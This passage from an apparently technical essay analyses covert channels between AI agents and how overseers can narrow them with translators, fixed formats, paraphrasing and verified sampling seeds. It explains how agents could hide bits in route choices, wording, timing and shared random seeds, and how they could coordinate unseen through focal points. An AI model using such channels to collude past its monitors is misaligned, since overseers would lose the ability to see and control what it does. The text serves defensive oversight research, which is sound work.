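If Y is the original message, the total is again I(S;M), so the translation gives no protection. A developer could easily cause this by accident, for example by keeping the original messages in a debugging log that both agents can search. Training the receiver on that log later would also expose it to the originals, but more slowly.

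Forwarding only the translation also removes information that the receiver needs. The second warehouse robot, which knows only the aisle, must search 4.5 bins on average instead of one, and agents in the driving game earned less reward when messages went through a translator. A more detailed translation would help, but every bit it removes from the residue goes into the gloss, where it could still carry hidden content. This is an improvement only if the overseer can understand that content, and a gloss can contain patterns that its reader never notices.

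### Eight good routes

Suppose a robot has to propose a delivery route and eight routes are equally short. It has a signal for each route, and the translator describes each route exactly, so the residue is zero. The robot can still choose a route to send a hidden instruction. If it and the receiving robot share a list that matches each route to an instruction, the receiver learns log₂ 8 = 3 bits from the choice. The overseer reads an accurate description of one of the shortest routes.

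A better translator would not remove the hidden content, because that content is in the message's meaning, which translation preserves. Anwar and colleagues found that hidden content in a text's meaning survived even aggressive paraphrasing almost intact.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proves the general rule that if the sender can freely choose among k acceptable plans and the receiver can tell them apart, the choice can carry log₂ k bits. The sender may have to send fewer bits to keep its choices looking normal. If the robot ordinarily picks one of the eight routes half the time and splits the rest equally among the other seven, keeping to those frequencies limits it to about 2.4 bits.

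Tailor's remedy is to let a public random number, rather than the sender, choose between the acceptable plans. Neither agent can influence the number, and software rejects any message that doesn't follow the rule, so the route carries no information about the hidden content. But somebody has to know which plans are acceptable, which is easy for eight routes on a map and much harder for a request like "draft a plan for this project". If only the sending robot can see which routes are blocked, it still has a free choice in which ones it reports as blocked, though the overseer can compare that report with the facts.

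In Tailor's tests with small open models, hidden content was easier to recover when a task had many acceptable answers. A program trained to recover it beat guessing by about 35 percentage points on planning and negotiation tasks, but by only about 2 points on summarizing. Enforcing the full set of rules was slow, with a median delay of 27.5 seconds per turn when every message had a cryptographic proof.

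### The same meaning in different words

The wording of a gloss can also depend on the original message in ways that don't affect the gloss's meaning. Take the robots that use two signals for each bin, one for when the battery is high and one for when it is low. Forwarding "bin 12" for both signals would remove the battery level. But if the translator writes "go to bin 12" for one signal and "head to bin 12" for the other, the receiver could learn the battery level from the verb, while an overseer would take the two phrases to mean the same thing.

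If N is the meaning of the gloss and W its wording, then

I(M;G) = I(M;N) + I(M;W|N)

In this example, the meaning conveys 6 bits and the wording conveys 1 bit. This can happen without anyone planning it, because back-translation and similar training reward a translator for marking every distinction in some way.

Developers can remove the wording term, I(M;W|N), by making the words depend only on the meaning, or on the meaning and random choices independent of the message. A fixed list of phrases is the strictest way to do this. British soldiers in the First World War could send home a printed card, which Gloucestershire County Council reproduces for schools, and cross out the sentences that didn't apply, such as "I am quite well". The army destroyed any card with extra writing. A card with ten sentences, each either kept or crossed out, could convey at most 10 bits. A soldier could use it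 to tell his family that he was wounded and in hospital, but not where the wound was.

The poet Wilfred Owen used even this card to send his mother a secret message, according to the Ransom Center (2012), an archive at the University of Texas. They had agreed that if he crossed out "I am being sent down to base" twice, he was heading for the front line. A clerk who copied the remaining sentences onto a fresh card would have removed that signal, just as forwarding only the translation removes the residue. But a signal that depended on which sentences Owen kept would have survived the copying.

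### What standard formats cost

A standard format is less strict than a phrase list. It has fixed fields, such as "status" and "next action", and may restrict what an agent can put in them. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* describes a precedent from network security, a firewall that rewrites traffic as it passes. The paper introduces "minimal requisite fidelity", which Los Alamos National Laboratory explains as a level of accuracy that users find acceptable but that destroys covert channels.

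Internet traffic suits this treatment because standards define what each part means. Agents' messages have no such standard, so a developer has to decide how much precision the receiver needs. If a robot can promise a delivery at any minute within an hour, its choice of minute can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. Rounding the time to the nearest quarter of an hour reduces this to 2 bits, but the receiver can no longer plan to the minute.

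The effect on performance varies widely between models. In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) gave each of 25 agents an encrypted message that only one other agent could decode. The agents could talk only to their neighbours, so they had to pass messages along, either in a fixed format or in free text. Free text raised the average success rate for most of the eleven models and lowered it for four. With the agents in a line, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55% of the time in the fixed format and 96% in free text. In another arrangement, Gemma4-31B succeeded 100% of the time in the fixed format and 83% in free text. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

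*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured how many facts survive when each agent sees only the previous agent's message and rewrites it, much as in forwarded translation. Each starting message contained twelve facts, and the experiment compared five formats. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six steps in every format. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters had trouble with the first conversion. It kept 76.5% and 80% of the facts in two rigid formats, compared with 96.2% in ordinary prose with an instruction to preserve every detail.

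The small model's 80% was for JSON, a common format with labelled fields. JSON lost only another 4.7 points over the remaining steps, while the careful prose lost 14.5. A rigid format can therefore be hard to convert a message into but stable afterward. It doesn't correct mistakes, though. When Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway along, the wrong name remained at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. A translator's error would probably persist just as reliably.

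Some of the drop in performance may come from instructions that don't suit the format. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), tuning the agents' prompts raised scores by 4.3 points on average when messages had fixed fields with restricted values, and by 1.6 points when messages were free text. According to the paper, the fixed format also limits how freely agents can express task-specific details.

Standardizing messages can even save money. In *What Should Agents Say?* (2026), limiting messages to what later agents need in order to act cut token use by 38.7% on average while preserving or improving performance. An overseer would want much the same rule, since anything the receiver doesn't need could carry hidden content.

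Tailor compared a fixed format with paraphrasing on the same tasks:

| Treatment of messages | Recovery of hidden content, above guessing | Exact task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 points | 62.5% |
| Paraphrase | 24.1 points | 59.7% |
| Fixed format | 0.0 points | 83.3% |

The fixed format looks better on both counts, but hidden information could still get through. Agents could choose between permitted values, and by Tailor's theorem a free choice can carry information. The zero shows only that the programs Tailor tested didn't recover any. The tasks also had well-defined answers that fit into fields, unlike many real tasks.

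### Rewording by somebody else

Independent rewording still allows free text, but the sender no longer chooses the exact words. Wartime censors did this by hand. Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016) retells a story about a telegram sent from Sweden to New York during the First World War, which read "Father is dead". A British censor changed "dead" to "deceased", and the reply soon came back, "Is father dead or deceased?" The story may be embellished, but in it the rewording apparently destroyed a signal, and the receiver's question revealed that there was a code.

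Rewording removes the hidden channel only if the new wording doesn't depend on the original wording, so the paraphraser has to choose between "go to" and "head to" without regard to which verb the sender used.

Thorough rewording also damages content. Anwar and colleagues tried a light and an aggressive paraphraser on summaries of loan applications. The light one preserved the substance in 97% of cases, according to a language model that compared the versions, but often left hidden content in place. The aggressive one removed more of what was hidden in wording or layout, but damaged the substance in 16% of summaries (12% to 24% across the sets they tested). An income of $11,457 became "more than $11,000", and one summary presented annual expenses as monthly, making them twelve times too high.

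Such errors can push decisions in one direction. On 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them, aggressive paraphrasing reduced a model's overall accuracy in judging the applications by only 3 percentage points. But its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected, and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted. The paraphraser had blurred details, such as high expenses, that were the reasons for rejection.

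A paraphraser can also learn to make hidden content explicit. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the difference between what the receiver and an uninformed reader could get from a text, without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the difference, mainly by making the text more useful to the uninformed reader. The task was simple coin tracking, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could reward the paraphraser directly.

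### Length, number and timing

Rewriting a message doesn't conceal that somebody sent it. If a job can reasonably take anywhere from one to eight messages, the number of messages can carry 3 bits, even if they all have the same gloss. The receiver also notices when each message arrives. If T stands for the number and timing of the messages, then

I(S;G,T) ≤ I(S;G) + H(T|G)

The length of a gloss is already part of G, but an overseer who reads for meaning will probably not pay attention to it.

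A developer can shrink H(T|G) by having the translator release one gloss of fixed length every ten seconds, with filler when there is nothing to report. If messages are ready at random moments, each waits five seconds on average. A gloss longer than the fixed length has to lose some detail or wait for the next slot.

Agents that share a workplace can communicate without going through the translator. One robot may be able to see where another parks, and two software agents may be able to see changes in the same files. Tailor accounts for timing, tool use and actions in the environment by assigning each a maximum number of bits and adding these to the total, so the total is only as reliable as those maximums.

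### Checking how a model chose its words

A developer can also limit how freely a model can choose its words while it writes by recording the seed that the software uses to pick tokens and having a trusted copy of the model check the result.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a system that logs each input, reply and seed, and a separate server checks a random selection of the entries. The server runs the model once over the finished reply to get the probabilities at every position, then uses the seed to determine the expected token at each one. Processing text this way is typically three to ten times faster than generating it.

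The server accepts any token that rounding differences could plausibly have produced. If it would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, a tampered program can hide at most

Σ log₂ Aₜ

bits in the reply. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. If there were two acceptable options each time, a reply of 500 tokens would have about ten open choices and could carry about 10 bits. The reduction of more than 99.5% for the Qwen model comes from a count of this kind.

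These figures assume that the log and the server are trustworthy, that a thief can't predict which replies the server will check, and that the timing of replies carries no information. They also concern tampering with the sampling software. Running the same check on a translator would show that nobody had tampered with how its words were sampled, but a translator that has learned to write "go to" for one signal and "head to" for another would still pass.

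For the sending agent, the check can sometimes replace Tailor's public random number. A model that is indifferent between eight routes gives each a probability of one in eight. The seed then determines which route it picks, and nobody has to list the routes in advance. But if something in the model's input has made it favour the fifth route for a hidden reason, the trusted copy will favour that route too, because it reads the same input.

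## How small must the remaining capacity be to be safe?

Fixed formats, independent rewording and checked random seeds can reduce what agents hide to a few bits per message, but seldom to nothing. Computer security has had the same problem since the 1970s and has usually tolerated hidden channels that are slow enough. A low rate stops agents from copying a large file to each other, but it may not prevent harm that depends on a single bit.

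### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program's owner must not learn the data but has to receive a bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount.

Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the service's bill would reduce the leak through it to "a few bits or tens of bits". To reduce it to zero, the customer would have to work out the bill, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. A similar rule would have to cover every other way the service could signal, such as slowing the computer down for other programs. Since enforcing this could take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the remaining channels instead when customers can accept some leakage.

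The US Department of Defense put numbers on this idea in a standard for secure computers that it adopted in 1985. The standard's section on the subject, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, and the government handbook that followed, Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, set out roughly this policy:

| Rate of the hidden channel | What to do |
|---|---|
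| Over 100 bits per second | Don't call the computer secure |
| Over 1 bit per second | Remove the channel or slow it to 1 bit per second, wherever possible |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Remove it if possible, otherwise accept it but be able to audit its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |

The reasons were practical. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it that fast. Channels slower than 1 bit per second were often deeply embedded in a system's design, and removing them could cost a lot or slow the system for legitimate users. Gligor concedes that no specific security policy justifies either 1 or 0.1 bits per second.

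The acceptable rate for a hidden channel depends on the data it could leak, and it differs by a factor of five million between two of Gligor's examples. In the first, a computer processes up to 10,000 secret satellite pictures of about 2.1 million bits each, and the acceptable rate is 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, leaking one picture would take about 210 seconds. An hour of leaking would reveal less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably catch a channel that ran for that long. In the second example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, an entire key would leak in less than 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this computer, so that a key expires before all of it has leaked.

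The general thresholds would not protect the warehouse. If a robot sends one signal a minute and each translation omits 3 bits, the hidden channel has a capacity of 0.05 bits per second. That falls below the policy's thresholds, but each signal could still select one of eight prearranged instructions.

The US government's current catalogue of security controls has a less specific requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control isn't part of the catalogue's low, moderate or high baseline.

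### Short messages and lucky guesses

Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel can have a capacity of zero and still deliver a short message perfectly. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that takes 1 tick of the clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, which makes the capacity

C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0

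as n grows without limit. Yet 4 bits arrive in 15 ticks with no errors. If a tick lasts one second, 10 bits take 17 minutes and 30 bits take 34 years. Another of their channels carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, so it too has zero capacity.

If a developer found a leaky translator after a day and replaced it, the long-run rate of hidden communication would be zero, but the receiving agent would already have whatever the sender passed on that day. Because a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message, Moskowitz and Kang propose using a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. Designers specify how long a message they will tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what accuracy.

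An average can also hide a large risk that somebody will guess a secret. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith made this point in 2009, and Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, works through a comparison of two programs that illustrates it. For a random 64-bit secret, the figures are:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| What it prints | The whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise "1" | The last nine bits of the secret |
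| Average leakage | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the secret in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

Program B leaks slightly more on average, but Program A is worse. A translator could resemble Program A if, for example, it left out 8 bits of every eighth message and nothing from the others, which would make its average residue 1 bit per message.

Capacity would have given a warning about Program A, because somebody who could choose the secret could make the program print about 2⁶¹ different things, which is a capacity of 61 bits. With noisy channels, however, even capacity can understate what one message reveals, as *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) points out. Take a yes-or-no signal that noise reverses 31.6% of the time. Its capacity is

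1 − h(0.316) = 0.1 bits

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. That sounds negligible. But a receiver who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of guessing the answer now has a 68.4% chance.

### A thousand messages at 0.1 bits

If a developer limits two agents to 0.1 hidden bits per message, the agents can pass each other at most 100 bits in 1,000 messages, about enough for a twelve-letter word at eight bits per letter.

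A remaining capacity of 0.1 bits per message is a serious obstacle to copying files. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits, so it would take 80 million messages, or two and a half years at one message a second. A one-terabyte file would take two and a half million years. But the protection depends on the total traffic. If 1,000 pairs of agents divided the megabyte between them, they could finish in under a day.

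Coordination takes far less capacity. Suppose the agents have prepared two actions, and each works only if both agents choose it. They agree half the time if each flips a coin, but can agree every time if one sends the other a single bit. Ten messages with a capacity of 0.1 bits each have room for that bit on average. With the noisy signal above, if one agent repeated its choice in 9 messages and the other went with the majority, they would agree 88% of the time, rising to 97% with 25 messages.

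A signal to begin also requires few bits. If one agent can tell the other to start at any one of 1,000 messages, the choice of message conveys about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). That averages 0.01 bits per message, a tenth of what the developer allowed.

### Strategic confinement

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits Lampson's bill, but here the customer cannot calculate the correct amount because the billing routine is hidden inside an old proprietary program. The customer can check only that the amount looks plausible, so the only guarantee left is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills.

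The service and its owner are also now capable agents that share a lot of knowledge about the world. An ordinary program that leaked ten bits wouldn't select the ten most damaging ones. An agent can work out which fact about the customer would do the most harm, such as a diagnosis or a high risk of defaulting on a loan. The owner can work out the same thing and will expect the bill to reveal that fact. The two agents therefore don't need any capacity to agree on the question, and the bill has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit.

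Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on information implies a limit on harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The two agents have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

When the harm is spread over many bits, ordinary rate limits often satisfy the last condition. Schroeder de Witt accepts this, so the argument doesn't undermine rate limits as a defense against copying files.

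Schroeder de Witt argues that better monitoring models mainly help an overseer find hidden channels and narrow them, which is little use if agents can coordinate with a single bit. More capable agents can also do more with whatever bits are left, so monitoring may not keep pace as both improve.

The note contains no theorem or experiment of its own, but its central point is hard to dispute, because a count of bits doesn't measure what the bits are about. Keeping the capacity below the entropy of a fact prevents the sender from conveying it reliably, but the receiver may still guess it more accurately, as the jump from 50% to 68.4% shows. Rare facts also have very little entropy. A diagnosis that applies to one customer in 1,000 has only 0.011 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits per customer would be nine times too high.

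### Agreeing without a message

The argument depends on agents being able to settle on the same thing without discussing it, as people often can. If two strangers are offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they have a 1% chance of matching by picking at random. But many people choose 1, 50 or 100, which makes a match more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices *focal points*.

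In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They based the score on the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. When players were told simply to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When players were told to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer sometimes depended on culture.

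Models from the same family coordinated substantially better, much as sharing a base model strengthens subliminal learning. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so this strategy would fail if the model's partner saw the options in a different order.

This makes Schroeder de Witt's assumption plausible, especially for copies of one model, but the questions were harmless and had a short list of answers. Finding the most damaging fact in a customer's records is more open-ended, and nobody appears to have tested whether two models would choose the same fact. Focal points also aren't secret, because an overseer with a copy of the model could ask it the same question and see which answers it favours. This could work even if, as Schroeder de Witt argues, an outsider who can't rerun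 the agents' training generally can't predict their conventions.

Agents with a common source of random numbers don't even need focal points. *Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) shows that they can produce any joint pattern of behaviour without communicating, provided they agreed on a rule beforehand and are free to choose their actions. For instance, two agents with two prepared actions could each seed the same random number generator with the time of day and use its output to choose between them. Their choices would match every time, and closing every channel between them wouldn't prevent this. An overseer who didn't know the rule would see only choices that looked random.

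This changes when one agent has to respond to a fact that only the other can see. Call the fact X and the second agent's action Y. If there are many such decisions, Cuff and colleagues prove that the first agent must send at least

R ≥ I(X;Y)

bits per decision. Suppose a conveyor stops only when two robots press the same one of two buttons, and that either button works. The robots can agree in advance to press the left one. If a different button works each day, chosen at random, and only the first robot can see which, the second robot needs one bit a day to get it right every time.

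### What a low rate does prevent

The same theorem is a good argument for rate limits. If the robots can pass only 0.1 bits a day, the second robot can press the working button on at most 68.4% of days, because 1 − h(0.316) = 0.1. If they saved up bits for ten days, the second robot could be right once, but the other nine days would have passed by then. A rate limit is therefore much better at stopping agents from continually responding to new information than at stopping them from acting together once.

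The "miracle" theorem in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* also limits the harm that b bits can add, however cleverly the sender chooses them. Let V₀ be the greatest harm the receiver could expect to cause with no message at all, and V_b the greatest it could expect to cause with b bits. If harm can't be negative, then

V_b ≤ 2^b × V₀

The receiver has at most 2^b responses, one for each possible message. Any one of them would cause at most V₀ of expected harm if the receiver used it for every message. Using it for only one message causes no more harm than that, so all the responses together cause at most 2^b × V₀ of expected harm.

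Suppose the receiver has one attempt at a six-digit code. Without help, its chance of guessing correctly is one in a million. One bit raises this to at most two in a million, and ten bits to about one in a thousand. So one bit is dangerous only if the receiver already had a good chance of doing damage without it, as in the two-button example.

This bound has two weaknesses. First, it doubles with every additional bit, so 20 bits are enough for the code, and the 100 bits that 1,000 messages allow could multiply the expected harm by up to about 10³⁰. Second, it compares the harm with the worst the receiver could do blindly, even though the receiver might never have acted blindly. Suppose the owner of Lampson's service is an insurer that would like to refuse cover to customers with a certain diagnosis. It could hurt them by refusing everybody, but then it would lose its business. One bit about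 each customer lets it refuse only the people with the diagnosis. Actual harm then rises from none to a great deal, although the bound still holds.

### Setting a limit for one bit

Gligor's reasoning about encryption keys suggests setting the limit according to the smallest message that would do damage and the time or number of messages available for sending it. If that message is a choice between two equally likely options, keeping the receiver's chance of guessing right at 51% or less requires that the whole conversation reveal no more than 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits. Over 1,000 messages, this is 0.0000003 bits per message, roughly 350,000 times less than the 0.1 bits in the earlier example. Checking this limit with a swap test would take tens of thousands of runs.

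Reducing a channel's capacity can slow a system substantially long before the capacity gets that low. Gligor reports that giving programs a slightly randomized clock slowed one computer system by only 5% to 6%, but the slowdown can be much larger. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which every user votes on each update and a single rejection blocks it, so one user can signal to another by rejecting. Making users reject at random would add noise to this channel. If 15 users each do so 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an ordinary update takes nearly five attempts on average.

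If a low enough rate is impractical, developers can try to limit the damage instead. Gligor's keys would be safer if they expired sooner, for example. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that undetected communication can't cause unacceptable harm. For two agents with two prepared actions, that would mean neither action does serious damage even when both agents choose it.
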